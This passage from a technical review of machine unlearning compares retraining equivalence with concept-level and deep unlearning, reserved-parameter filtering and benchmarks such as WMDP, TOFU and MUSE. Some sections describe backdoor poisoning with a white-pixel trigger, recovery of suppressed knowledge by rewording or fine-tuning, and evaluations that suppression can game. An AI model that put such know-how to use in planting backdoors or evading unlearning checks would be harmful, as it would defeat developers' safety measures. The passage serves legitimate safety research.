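The missed documents could in principle teach the whole network. To measure how much they did, Shilov and colleagues trained a model of 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, then tried to remove its knowledge of Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After they deleted the reserved parameters, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had read 965,000 tokens of it. Less than 1% of what the missed text could have taught had leaked into the rest of the network, whereas all of it would have if they had used a filter that missed the same text.

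Shilov and colleagues plausibly suggest that this works because, once the reserved parameters have begun to handle Spanish, new Spanish text changes those parameters most, whether or not it is labeled. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

Their second experiment used real labels with natural mistakes. They trained a model of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, comparing their method with two filters. One filter deleted only articles labelled as biology, and the other also deleted those labelled as medicine, chemistry or the environment. At any given level of general ability, their method removed more biology than either filter, although it needed about 5% more computing power to reach that level. Relearning biology took 92 million tokens of fine-tuning after either their method or the stricter filter, compared with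 13 million after RMU, an unlearning method for finished models.

This result is awkward for retraining equivalence. If the developer's list of biology articles is incomplete, the retrained model learns biology from the unlisted articles, and that knowledge is legitimate under the standard. The model with the reserved parameters fails the test because it knew less biology than the retrained model, even though that was what the developer wanted. If the list were complete, the conflict would mostly disappear, and Shilov and colleagues say they don't expect to do better than a perfect filter.

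Another 2026 experiment went further than filtering. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained a model of a billion parameters on filtered data and, between the ordinary training steps, added steps that made it worse at predicting medical text. Teaching it medicine afterwards took over 20 times as much text as teaching a model that had never seen medical text.

Work on reserved parameters is at an early stage. Shilov and colleagues measured how well their models predicted text but did not test what the models could do. Biology made up nearly 4% of the training tokens, probably far more than truly hazardous text does in a normal dataset. Shilov and colleagues also expect their models to be as vulnerable as filtered ones to information supplied in the prompt. A follow-up, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), gives each capability its own small module, which a developer can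 switch on for trusted users and off for everyone else.

### Broad subjects and narrow behaviours

Nearly all the successes involve broad subjects, such as medicine, biology or a whole language. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review guided by over 100 experts, concludes that filtering seems to limit harmful capabilities better when developers apply it to broad domains of knowledge than to narrower behaviours. It also lists practical difficulties: filtering is costly, texts can be mislabelled, the quality of the data can suffer, the internet contains many languages, and whether a text is harmful depends on its context.

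Toxic language is the usual example of a behaviour that filtering handles badly. In some experiments, models trained with less toxic text became easier to provoke into harmful answers, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs precise facts from a small share of documents to answer a virology question, but only ordinary words and a rough idea of rudeness to be rude. On this view, asking which documents taught a model to be rude makes little sense.

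Biology and chemistry look like good candidates for filtering, though narrow topics within them may not be. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) interprets existing work as showing durable results for entire fields of science and engineering, but not for niche scientific topics. This is likely because deleting a whole field also removes related facts, while deleting one niche topic leaves them for the model to generalise from. The same review lists hacking as an open question, because attacking and defending computer systems take much the same skills.

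### Evidence from frontier developers

Several large developers say they filter hazardous material from their training data, but as of 2025 O'Brien and colleagues found that none had explained precisely what they removed, how much, or how they tested the effect. Some of the filtering targets other content. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for personal data and sexual content, and leaves filters tailored to individual harms for future models.

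The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model before publishing the model's parameters in November 2026. Moonshot reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The previous model had scored 33%.

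This was not a retraining experiment. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model is built on the same base as the old one and differs mainly in its later training, so removing documents at that stage couldn't undo what the base had already learned. Still, even without the deleted material, the new model was far better at hacking than its predecessor. Most of the improvement probably came from general gains in programming and long tasks, though hazardous material that the filter missed could also have contributed.

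### How much did these models infer?

The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did no better than guessing on the cloze test, and Rathi and Radford's did no better than chance on medical exams. Models of these sizes were therefore weak at inferring the missing knowledge from the retain set, apart from whatever explains the 10 points on the multiple-choice test. For a similar model and a broad subject, a safety team could probably accept the retrained model.

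However, the unfiltered models weren't good at these subjects either. The one in *Deep Ignorance* was trained on the hazardous documents and still scored only 11 points above guessing on the cloze test. A model that retains so little of its training data is unlikely to deduce much that wasn't in it. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the model reached 50% on the original WMDP questions, and say that it can't compete with other models of its size. Kimi K3, the base of Moonshot's model, has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the *Deep Ignorance* model, although it uses only some of them for each token.

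Filter errors make the scores harder to interpret. Hazardous documents that a filter missed would raise a model's score, making it look as if the model had inferred what it had actually read. Deleting harmless documents by mistake would remove premises the model could have reasoned from, so it would look worse at inference than it is. This second error could be large with a word list that flags more harmless documents than hazardous ones.

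The tests also gave the models little opportunity for deduction. The *Deep Ignorance* models chose answers without writing out the steps that help current reasoning models combine facts, and Rathi and Radford's models had only brief training in answering questions. Rathi and Radford think the benefits of filtering might shrink again in very capable models, which could learn a subject from the few documents that slip through or from a handful of examples found by a search tool. They add that such a model would have to reason at length about an unfamiliar subject, which would give a monitor more opportunity to catch it.

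Agents with search tools are the most obvious gap. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) ranks filtering among the most durable defences for models whose parameters are public, but warns that it doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone gives it. The open-book test in *Deep Ignorance* gave the model the right abstract. An agent would have to find the abstract, realise that it matters and combine it with other sources, and the test doesn't measure how well a filtered model would do that. A proper test would require training a large reasoning model twice, with and without the hazardous documents, and letting both versions search. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes even today's filtering experiments as potentially expensive, error-prone and slow to produce results.

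## Does the fault lie in the standard or in the choice of what to remove?

Retraining equivalence lets a model keep whatever it learned from hazardous documents that a filter missed, because those documents were never in the forget set. One could blame this on the standard or on the choice of forget set. If the developer had put every hazardous document in the forget set, the retrained model would have read none of them.

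Triantafillou and colleagues propose a repair along these lines. They keep a retrained model as the target but change which documents it trains without.

### Removing a topic instead of a list

They start from the difference between training and learning. Training reduces a model's errors on a fixed set of examples, while learning reduces its errors on the wider population those examples came from. For example, a classifier trained on a few thousand photographs of cats can also recognise cats it has never seen. They argue that the same distinction applies to removal. Untraining undoes the effect of training on particular examples, while concept-level unlearning removes the topic or behaviour that the examples illustrate.

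The full concept set C contains every training example that expresses the topic or behaviour. The forget set F contains the ones the developer has found. As before, A is the training procedure, D the full training set and U the unlearning procedure.

Untraining: U(A(D), F) is indistinguishable from A(D without F).

Concept-level unlearning: U(A(D), F) is indistinguishable from A(D without C).

The left-hand sides are the same because the procedure starts from the same model and forget set in both cases. Only the model it has to match is different. "Indistinguishable" can mean satisfying the (ε, δ) inequalities or being close by some other measure, and Triantafillou's group leaves that choice open.

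Suppose the training data contains 10,000 documents on a hazardous topic and the developer has found 100 of them. The original model scores 70% on the multiple-choice test. A model retrained without the 100 listed documents is still trained on the other 9,900, so it would probably score close to 70% too. A model retrained without all 10,000 might score 45%. Untraining the 100 documents therefore means changing almost nothing, and a method that lowered the score to 45% would fail by removing too much. That method could succeed under the concept-level definition, while one that left the score at 70% would fail.

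If the developer had found all 10,000 documents, F and C would be the same set, and the two targets would be identical. The 45% score given earlier for a model retrained without "the hazardous documents" relied on the implicit assumption that the developer had found them all.

Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model trained to classify shapes. The forget set contains two circles and a star. After untraining, the model still gets the two circles right, because it can learn about circles from the many that remain, but it gets the star wrong, because few other stars remain. After concept-level unlearning, it gets every circle and every star wrong, including those outside the forget set.

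The distinction also changes which tests make sense. Membership inference, which estimates whether a given example was in the training data, is a reasonable check on whether a developer has untrained the 100 documents. A model could pass that check and still retain knowledge of the whole topic from the other 9,900.

The new definition also helps when researchers cannot see a language model's training data, which is often the case. Their forget sets may then contain documents that the model never read. Retraining without those documents would mean retraining on the same data, so untraining would require no change to the model. But a document can illustrate a topic whether or not it was in the training data. Triantafillou and colleagues suggest that one could broaden the concept-level definition to cover such forget sets.

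### When the developer has found only part of the bad data

The difference between the two tasks is large in practice, at least for image classifiers. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) corrupted part of a training set and then gave each removal method only some of the corrupted images to remove. They knew the full concept set because they had corrupted the images themselves.

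In one experiment, researchers took 500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. They turned about 0.3% of each picture's pixels white, in the bottom right corner, and labelled all 500 as the same class. A classifier trained on this data learns a backdoor, meaning it tends to put any picture with the white mark into that class.

Goel's team then identified between 10% and 100% of the poisoned images and retrained without them. Removing all 500 got rid of the backdoor. Removing fewer than 400 brought no improvement, so a hundred or so poisoned images among nearly 50,000 were enough for the model to learn the whole backdoor again. The team saw similar trends when they poisoned only 0.2% of the data, or 100 images.

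Methods that imitate retraining by training further on the retain set did badly for the same reason. The exception was selective synaptic dampening, which shrinks parameters that matter much more to the forget set than to the rest of the data. Given only 50 of the 500 poisoned images, it removed the backdoor. A model retrained without those 50 images would have kept the backdoor, so the method had to depart from retraining to do what the developer wanted. However, it needed careful tuning and lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by about 9 percentage points.

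Dampening also failed completely at another task, in which Goel and colleagues swapped the labels on half of the cat pictures and half of the dog pictures, teaching the classifier to confuse the two. Retraining helped steadily more as they identified more of the mislabelled pictures. They suggest that a backdoor depends on a few parameters, which a method can find from a handful of examples, while the confusion is spread over many.

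Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, explain these differences by how much the corrupted examples have in common, which they call regularity. Random labelling errors have nothing in common, so an error that the developer misses does little harm beyond its own picture. Poisoned pictures all share the white mark and the wrong label. A model needs only a few of them to learn to link the mark to the label, and it then gives that label to every picture with the mark.

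Their own method, REM, adds new neurons to the trained network and removes the known corruption from the old ones. It then trains the enlarged network on all the data, directing any returning corruption into the new neurons, and finally deletes those neurons. They resemble the reserved parameters in Shilov and colleagues' work, but REM adds them after the model has finished training.

Schoepf and colleagues tested REM on 1,000 corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The corruptions were random errors, swapped classes and a white mark, and the developer knew about 10% to 100% of the corrupted images. On average, the models gave these images their correct labels 35% of the time with no unlearning, 54% after retraining without the known corrupted images and 81% with REM. All three models scored around 90% on clean images. The averages include cases in which the developer knows about all of the corruption,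 so they overstate how well retraining works when the developer knows about only a little of it.

Goel and colleagues conclude that retraining stops being the gold standard once some of the bad data is unknown. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026), whose main subject is deletion for privacy, repeats this conclusion as background. Goel's team also points out that untraining is a computational problem, since anyone with enough computing power can solve it by retraining. Removing a concept when only some examples of it are known is also a statistical problem, because the developer has to infer what the missing examples look like. Results in learning theory suggest that this may be impossible, even with more computing power, when the known examples are few and the pattern is hard to detect.

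Text about a hazardous topic probably contains both kinds of material. The general principles of a subject recur across documents, so a model could learn them from a few that the developer missed. A measurement such as the temperature at which the new glue fails is more like a random label, and it survives only if one of the missed documents gives it. This is a loose extrapolation from pictures, because a corrupted picture has a correct label that the model can go back to, whereas a model that has forgotten a hazardous topic has no better answer to restore. The correct label can even help with removal. On medical scans with only two possible labels, one more method succeeded because knowing that a label was wrong was enough to know the right one.

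### Where a concept ends

The researchers in these experiments had made the concept themselves and could list every example of it, which nobody can do for hazardous knowledge. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that a developer may be unable to specify the full concept set, and that a partial forget set does not determine which concept it stands for. For example, a forget set of two circles and a star could stand for "circles and stars" or "shapes without a right angle". Similarly, a hundred papers on one family of viruses are also papers on virology, and most are probably technical articles in English. The unlearning procedure has to apply one of these descriptions, and with the wrong one it would remove too little or far too much.

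A developer could describe the concept in words, but Yoon and colleagues show that such a description soon needs interpreting. If a model must forget how to help with bomb-making, should it lose only step-by-step instructions or also the chemistry behind them? If it must forget that Paris is the capital of France, may it still state that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France? "Forget Stephen King" could refer to his life, his books, quotations from them or discussion of films based on them.

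Bogen and colleagues find the same difficulty with Spider-Man. If a developer removes every copyrighted picture of him, photographs of people in Spider-Man costumes remain, but removing comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue and everything with a human shape would take out much more than Spider-Man. They grant that some training data is dangerous in itself and that a developer can simply delete it. But much of the safety concern comes from material that is harmless or useful on its own, such as school chemistry, and removing all of it would probably be excessive.

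This weakens one of the main reasons for using retraining as the standard, that it avoids arguments about what the model ought to know. Concept-level unlearning brings those arguments back, because someone has to decide what belongs to C. Two developers who drew different but sensible boundaries around C would have different retrained models to match, and either could call theirs the gold standard.

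How much the exact boundary matters depends on the subject. For broad subjects, the filtering experiments suggest that it matters less than one might fear. When Shilov and colleagues filtered biology out of Wikipedia, relearning it took 85 million tokens after the narrower of two filters and 92 million after the stricter one. In *Deep Ignorance*, three filters deleted different amounts of ordinary biology, but the resulting models scored within about 2.5 points of each other on the cloze test. In these cases, moving the boundary affected the amount of harmless material lost more than it affected the model's knowledge of the hazard.

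A narrow topic leaves less room for error, because the documents just outside its boundary are the most likely to help a model reconstruct what was removed. Cyber capabilities may not have a usable boundary, because a concept set covering every document that contributes to them would include most of the code in the training data.

Triantafillou and colleagues exclude such cases by limiting their definition to those where removing a well-defined part of the training data gives a meaningful model to compare with. Their example of an excluded capability is edge detection, finding the outlines of objects in a picture, which a vision model may learn from all sorts of images. The exclusion is reasonable, but it covers much of what worries safety teams. Planning a long project and working out why an experiment failed are also skills without a natural set of source documents, and both would help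 someone who had dangerous instructions but could not carry them out.

### A complete list still leaves the premises

Even if a developer could list the concept set perfectly, a model trained without it could work out some of its contents. In the tiger example, F and C were already the same, yet the model could still put a tiger together. Triantafillou's group explicitly sets such limits aside.

The experiment on protein models comes closest to testing a complete list of what to remove, because viruses are an unusually clearly defined category. The larger filtered models still inferred more about viral proteins than the smaller ones did, and a better list of viral proteins would not have prevented this.

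In the example with 10,000 documents, the repair therefore lowers the target from about 70% to 45%. It also keeps the rule against removing too much, so a method that lowered the score to 25% would still fail.

A developer could try to avoid this by adding the premises to the concept set C. But a lesson on acids is not an example of weapons knowledge, so C would no longer contain only documents that express the topic. The developer would be choosing documents by what the model could deduce from them, which is the different aim of deep unlearning, and would need a way to decide how much useful knowledge to give up.

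The choice of what to remove therefore explains some of the problems with retraining equivalence, but not all of them. A better list of documents to remove keeps hazardous ones out of training, but a model can still infer hazardous knowledge from the rest. Whether it is allowed to keep that knowledge depends on the standard.

### What should "machine unlearning" mean?

Yoon and colleagues respond to the same confusion in the opposite way. They would reserve "machine unlearning" for retraining equivalence with a precisely specified forget set, which Triantafillou and colleagues call "untraining".

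For methods that pursue other aims, Yoon's group prefers names that describe what the methods do:

- *Suppression* lowers the probability of chosen outputs.
- *Obfuscation* scrambles a model's internal processing, so that its answers on a subject become unreliable.
- *Editing* overwrites one association with another, as when a model learns to give a new answer about a person.
- *Refusal* trains the model to decline or to answer "I don't know".

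Filters and other controls that leave the parameters unchanged are another category. Real systems may combine several categories, and Yoon's group does not treat them as strict.

They object to the guarantee implied by the word "unlearned", not to the methods themselves, and they agree that preventing a model from giving a dangerous answer is often enough. A company that announces that its model has "unlearned" a dangerous subject could mean that the model behaves as if it had never read the documents, or that it refuses to discuss them. If the model merely refuses, a user may get the information back by fine-tuning it or rephrasing the question.

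They see the difficulty of listing the right documents as a symptom of a deeper problem. The objective in safety work comes from a policy about what a model should and should not do, and different applications need different policies. A medical company and a children's homework service could reasonably want different answers about toxic chemicals from models trained on the same data. Retraining equivalence cannot account for that difference, because its target depends only on the training procedure and on which examples the developer removed.

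They also consider the objection that a retrained model may be the wrong reference, for two reasons. A model that has lost the relevant evidence may produce a plausible but false answer. A retrained model may also still give the right answer because the same information appears elsewhere in the data, so the forgetting would seem to have failed to someone who wanted the model to give no answer.

Yoon's group accepts both points as facts about retrained models but denies that they count against the definition. Machine unlearning, they argue, concerns the influence of a particular set of data. It does not guarantee that a model will be truthful or will never produce a certain answer. If an application requires a model to withhold information even when the remaining data contains it, that is a different objective and should have its own name and tests. They decline to judge which objective is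 preferable.

This reply is convincing about what the words mean, but accepting it means granting most of what a safety team would want to argue. Yoon's group describes the remaining data as "authorized", which makes sense if the complaint was that the developer had no right to use the forget set. A developer may have every right to use a chemistry textbook, but the model could still combine it with other sources to produce something dangerous. By the reply's reasoning, the retrained model is the wrong target for a safety team that needs more than retraining provides.

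Others would keep "unlearning" as a general term and add qualifiers, such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning". The word is already widely used, and qualifiers would be easier to introduce than a new vocabulary. Yoon and colleagues call this a reasonable compromise, provided each qualifier comes with a definite guarantee and a model to compare with. Otherwise, researchers could promise "data unlearning" in a paper's introduction and then report only that the model stopped giving the right answers.

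Triantafillou and colleagues are less satisfied with the similar pair "data unlearning" and "concept unlearning", because they find it unclear whether these terms describe the procedure's input or its result. Feeding a forget set to an unlearning algorithm might change nothing, remove the influence of a single example or erase a whole concept, and one could call any of these "data unlearning".

This part of the disagreement is about words. Both groups accept that a model retrained without 100 listed documents differs from one retrained without all 10,000, and neither disputes the other's account of any experiment. If a developer managed to list the full concept set, Yoon's group would also count removing it as machine unlearning, with C as the forget set. Any of the naming schemes would work if papers stated which model their methods were meant to match. Calling the safety team's goal "suppression"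 would make it clearer, but the team would still have to decide whether a score of 45% is good enough.

### When the forget set taught something useful

Retraining equivalence can also require a developer to give up an ability it would like to keep. Yoon and colleagues call such an ability a derived capability, meaning that training on the forget set helped produce it and that it extends beyond the examples in that set.

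Their main case is a company that trains a model on mathematical reasoning traces (step-by-step solutions). Another developer's frontier model generated the traces, and the company used them without permission. Several providers forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs, so the company may later have to make its model unlearn the traces. By then, however, the model has become better at mathematics in general.

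Suppose the model now solves 75% of a set of new problems, and a model retrained without the traces would solve 55%. Retraining equivalence requires the score to fall to 55%. If the company makes its model refuse the exact problems in the traces but leaves the score on new problems at 75%, it has kept most of what it gained from the unauthorised data. If instead the retain set contains enough other mathematics for the retrained model to reach 73%, the company may keep nearly all of the skill. The required score depends entirely on what the traces added to the rest of the data, and nobody can measure that without retraining the model or using a good substitute, such as a version saved before the traces went in.

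A test on the forget set may not reveal derived capabilities. In *The Erasure Illusion*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for this leftover knowledge in language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on a fantasy novel, toxic comments or the biology texts that accompany WMDP, then applied two common unlearning methods. They also generated new sentences that training on the forget set had made more probable, and chose ones whose internal representations were far from those of the original sentences. In 61.1% of cases, the usual measures of forgetting gave noticeably different results for the new and original sentences, and the new ones usually appeared less thoroughly forgotten.

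Jia and colleagues deliberately looked for sentences that would expose a problem, so the 61.1% does not estimate how often unlearning fails. They present the result as a gap between deleting data and deleting knowledge. But training on the forget set made the new sentences more probable, so a model that had never seen that set would presumably not show the same increase. If so, the unlearned models had probably failed at untraining too. The experiment did not include a retrained model for comparison, so it cannot settle this.

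A related experiment used a novel published after the model's original training ended. The researchers fine-tuned the model on it together with eleven other novels and fan fiction about them, then tried to remove the novel alone. The fan fiction sentences that least resembled the novel looked the least forgotten. A publisher who wanted the story gone would object to this, but retraining equivalence would allow some of it, because a model retrained without the novel would still have been trained on the fan fiction about it.

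A backdoor is also a derived capability, since an attacker plants poisoned pictures to teach the model a behaviour, not to make it remember the pictures. In this case, removing the capability is uncontroversial. Yoon and colleagues cite experiments in which existing unlearning methods often failed to remove the behaviour even when the forget set consisted entirely of poisoned examples. Retraining equivalence is the right target here, as long as the developer has found the poisoned data.

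The reasoning traces are a harder case because people can reasonably want different things. The provider whose outputs the company copied wants the advantage gone, and can argue that the company should not profit from data it had no right to use. The company's customers want a model that is good at mathematics. Yoon and colleagues accept that losing a useful skill is uncomfortable, but hold that the loss follows directly from their definition of machine unlearning. A method designed to keep the skill may be valuable, but it doesn't meet that definition.

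When a model has learned a skill from copied data, the skill's origin is a good reason to remove it. A safety team cares about what the knowledge could do and has little interest in which documents it came from. Hazardous documents may also teach a model something harmless, such as how to keep careful laboratory records, and retraining equivalence requires the model to lose whatever part of that skill it cannot learn elsewhere. If the model can deduce a dangerous fact from textbooks, the same standard requires it to keep the fact. A safety team would want the model to keep the harmless skill and lose the dangerous fact.

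The loss of useful knowledge may be small in practice, since the filter in *Deep Ignorance* barely reduced the models' general ability. The dangerous facts that a model keeps are a bigger worry, especially as models get better at reasoning. Someone concerned with data rights can accept those facts as the proper result of training on permitted documents, but someone trying to prevent a weapon from being built needs a different target.

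## What could a safety team aim for instead?

The most direct alternative is to test a model for hazardous knowledge and aim for a low score. In the multiple-choice example, a safety team would aim for 25%, the expected score from random guessing, and wouldn't need to know how a retrained model would score.

### A low score on hazardous questions

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, for this purpose. Its 3,668 multiple-choice questions serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. *ICCU* (2026) lists 1,987 on cybersecurity, 1,273 on biology and 408 on chemistry. Researchers apply an unlearning method to a finished model and check that its accuracy on these questions has fallen. They then test for side effects with MMLU, a general exam of about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects.

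This procedure doesn't require a retrained model. Models learn hazardous knowledge from text scattered through their original training data, so building a retrained model would mean finding that text and repeating the whole training run without it. Scoring a model on WMDP requires only the benchmark's questions, and the score comes close to measuring what a safety team cares about.

But a low score doesn't show why the model got the questions wrong. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that lowered a model's accuracy on the cybersecurity questions from 43.10% to 26.47%, nearly as low as guessing, while its MMLU score fell only from 58.90% to 58.05%. The method redirects the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, while the model is running, and leaves its parameters unchanged. Everything the model had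 learned was still there, and anyone who ran it without the extra step would get 43.10% again.

RMU, the unlearning method that Li and colleagues published with the benchmark, changes the model's parameters so that its middle layers turn hazardous text into something like random noise. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis which found that much of RMU's effect comes from noise the model adds when it detects a hazardous context, rather than from removing the knowledge.

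A careless scoring rule can even reward a model for knowing the answers. *EvoMU* (2026), which compares many candidate training objectives for unlearning, calculates its forgetting score as one minus the model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions. A model that guesses gets about 25% of the questions right and scores about 0.75, while one that always picks a wrong option scores a perfect 1. It could hardly do that without recognising the right option and avoiding it, so a safety team should treat accuracy well below 25% as a warning. *EvoMU* also used WMDP's biology questions as the forget set, so a high forgetting score may show only that the model has learned to fail questions of that kind. The paper describes WMDP as a test of suppression.

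Some other benchmarks include a retrained model. TOFU, which uses invented authors, compares the unlearned model's answer probabilities with those of a retrained one. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) describes MUSE (Machine Unlearning Six-Way Evaluation) as using text from the Harry Potter novels and BBC News. According to Yoon and colleagues, MUSE uses its retrained model to check for privacy leaks, by comparing how well membership inference works on the two models. For memorisation, it only measures how closely the unlearned model's output overlaps with the original text or the correct answer, and less overlap is better. A model that refuses every question about Harry Potter would do very well on that part, but a retrained model might not, since it could give a partly correct answer.

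| Benchmark | What the model should forget | Retrained model? | Sign of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Facts about invented authors | Yes | Answer probabilities like the retrained model's |
| MUSE | Harry Potter novels or BBC News articles | Yes, for the privacy test | Little overlap with the forgotten text; no more privacy leakage than the retrained model |
| RWKU | Real-world knowledge | No | Wrong answers, even to adversarial questions |
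| WMDP | Knowledge related to hazards | No | Low accuracy |

Good results on TOFU may not carry over to hazardous knowledge, because facts a model has just learned in fine-tuning may be easier to remove than facts it learned during its original training.

Comparing a model with a retrained one would expose a model that merely refuses to answer. It would also fail a model for losing hazardous knowledge that the retrained model still has. WMDP's aim is more suitable, but a low score needs support from harder tests. Yoon and colleagues note that rewording or translating a question is often enough to recover an answer that a model had seemingly forgotten. RWKU's adversarial questions are meant to catch this, although they too can only test the approaches their designers thought of.

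### Removing enough facts to block a deduction

Even a model that has truly lost a fact may be able to deduce it. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, set out a target that addresses this directly. Their example involves three facts about an invented family:

- Target: Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross.
- Fact A: Wyatt Ross's father is Xavier Ross.
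- Fact B: Camila Flores's husband is Xavier Ross.

If a developer removes only the target, anyone can ask the model for A and B and infer the target from them. Wu and colleagues call this kind of removal superficial unlearning. Deep unlearning requires that the target no longer follow from what remains in the model.

Write K for all the facts the model knew at first, Z for the facts that the unlearning method removed, L for a set of logical rules and t for the target. One rule in this example is that a woman's husband's child is also her child. The deductive closure Ω of a set of facts contains those facts and everything that follows from them by applying the rules as many times as possible. Deep unlearning requires that

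t ∉ Ω(K without Z, L)

where "∉" means "does not belong to". A developer could satisfy this by erasing everything, so Wu and colleagues also define a *minimal* deep unlearning set. This is a set of facts whose removal blocks the deduction, and from which the developer cannot spare even one fact without making the target deducible again. The family example has two, the target with A and the target with B.

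They measure success with two numbers. Recall is the share of a minimal set that the method removed, using whichever minimal set gives the highest share. Accuracy is the share of facts outside that set that the model still knows.

| The method removes | Recall | Accuracy | Can anyone deduce the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target only | 1/2 | 1 | Yes |
| The target and A | 1 | 1 | No |
| All three facts | 1 | 0 | No |

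Wu and colleagues tested this on 100 invented people with 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts and 48 rules. They fine-tuned four language models of up to 8 billion parameters on these facts, then tried four unlearning methods on 55 target facts, one at a time. No method reached 0.8 on both measures. The best result came from gradient ascent on a 7-billion-parameter model, which kept 77% of the other facts once recall had reached at least 0.8. Removing a single fact therefore also removed roughly 160 of the other 700. Gradient ascent could remove the target alone with little loss, but removing it deeply could require removing more than ten facts.

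The threshold of 0.8 was also lenient, because the target can still be deduced at any recall below 1. Blocking every deduction requires removing at least one minimal set in full, which would give a recall of 1.

Most of the losses were in related facts. After gradient ascent, the two larger models kept more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family relationships. If hazardous knowledge behaves similarly, removing it would first damage the ordinary biology or chemistry closest to it.

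These models and methods date from 2024 or earlier, and newer methods choose more carefully what to remove. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses facts about Harry Potter characters. Suppose a model should forget that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings. It can deduce this from Arthur being the father of both, or from Molly being the mother of both. Removing the two facts about Ron's parents is enough to block both deductions, so the model can keep the two about Ginny's.

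Their method searches for such chains automatically. It asks the model for related facts and reads further candidate names from the model's activations. Another language model checks whether each chain implies the target. The method then finds a minimum cut, the lowest-weight set of facts whose removal breaks every chain it found. Each fact's weight is the model's confidence in it, on the assumption that a confidently held fact is more worth keeping. Confidence is a weak substitute for usefulness, because a model may be very confident about trivia and unsure of something that a doctor needs.

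Wang and colleagues tried to remove 100 relationships from two models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B. They compared removing the targets alone, the targets with every supporting fact, and the targets with the minimum cut. These are the results for gradient ascent, where 1 is best in every column:

| Facts removed | Qwen: chains weakened | Qwen: nearby answers unchanged | Gemma: chains weakened | Gemma: nearby answers unchanged | Gemma: reasoning test |
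|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Targets and all support | 0.96 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Targets and minimum cut | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.70 |

Removing all the supporting facts from the Gemma model produced a perfect score for forgetting, but the model then gave none of its original answers about nearby facts and completely failed the reasoning test. The minimum cut avoided this damage but left the chains much stronger. On Qwen, the minimum cut weakened the chains considerably and changed about a quarter of the nearby answers.

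The method also worked less well as the list of targets grew. The average forgetting score across five unlearning methods on Qwen fell from 0.99 for 50 targets to 0.92 for 100 and 0.73 for 200. Wang and colleagues suggest the search may have found fewer of the chains for the added targets. A hazardous subject would involve far more than 200 facts.

The forgetting score counts a chain as broken if the model incorrectly answers a multiple-choice question about one of the chain's facts. It therefore has the same weakness as WMDP, because a model could have suppressed a fact and still be able to use it.

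In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models still use facts that they no longer state. In one example, the fact to forget is that Louis Joseph was a citizen of France. They ask the model which continent he held citizenship in, without mentioning France. A model that answers correctly may still know that he was a French citizen. This is the reverse of the Flores example, since the forgotten fact is now a premise rather than the conclusion.

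The results depended heavily on the type of reasoning. One method reduced an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 59% on direct questions and by 64% on simple chains like the one about Louis Joseph. On questions that required reasoning backwards from something false, the reduction was only 28%. Another method reduced the same model's accuracy by just 21% on direct questions but by 79% on questions answerable by elimination. In a few cases, accuracy rose after unlearning. A safety team that tested only direct questions and simple chains could therefore badly misjudge how much knowledge unlearning had removed.

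Deep unlearning is the only one of these targets that deals explicitly with deduction, so it conflicts most clearly with retraining equivalence. A model retrained without the target would keep A and B. Deep unlearning is harder to apply to chemistry, which lacks the short list of rules that family relationships have. Scientific inferences are often a matter of degree, as when similar glues suggest a range of likely temperatures, and nobody can write down every chain of inference that leads to a hazardous conclusion.

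The premises a developer would remove are also harmless and easy to find. A user can supply them in the prompt, or a model with a search tool can look them up. Deep unlearning therefore seems most useful when a deduction depends on a fact that few people need and that is hard to find elsewhere.

### Distance from a whole category of text

Working fact by fact would be hopeless for a subject as large as virology. Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2025), in *Distributional Machine Unlearning via Selective Data Removal*, define a target for entire categories of data, such as profane comments. They treat each category as a probability distribution, which gives the chance of drawing any particular text from it. Let p₁ be the distribution of the unwanted category, p₂ the distribution of the data worth keeping, and p the distribution of the training data after editing. Distributional unlearning requires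 two things:

KL(p₁ ‖ p) ≥ α (removal)

KL(p₂ ‖ p) ≤ ε (preservation)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence. It measures how much worse, on average, someone predicts data from the first distribution if they assume that it comes from the second. It is zero when the two are the same. The first condition therefore makes the edited data a poor guide to the unwanted category, and the second keeps it a good guide to everything else. The developer chooses α and ε. (This ε has a different meaning from the one in the definition of approximate unlearning.)

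The two goals compete once α is large enough. For bell-shaped distributions with the same spread, Allouah and colleagues proved that the smallest possible damage is

ε = (√α − √KL(p₁ ‖ p₂))²

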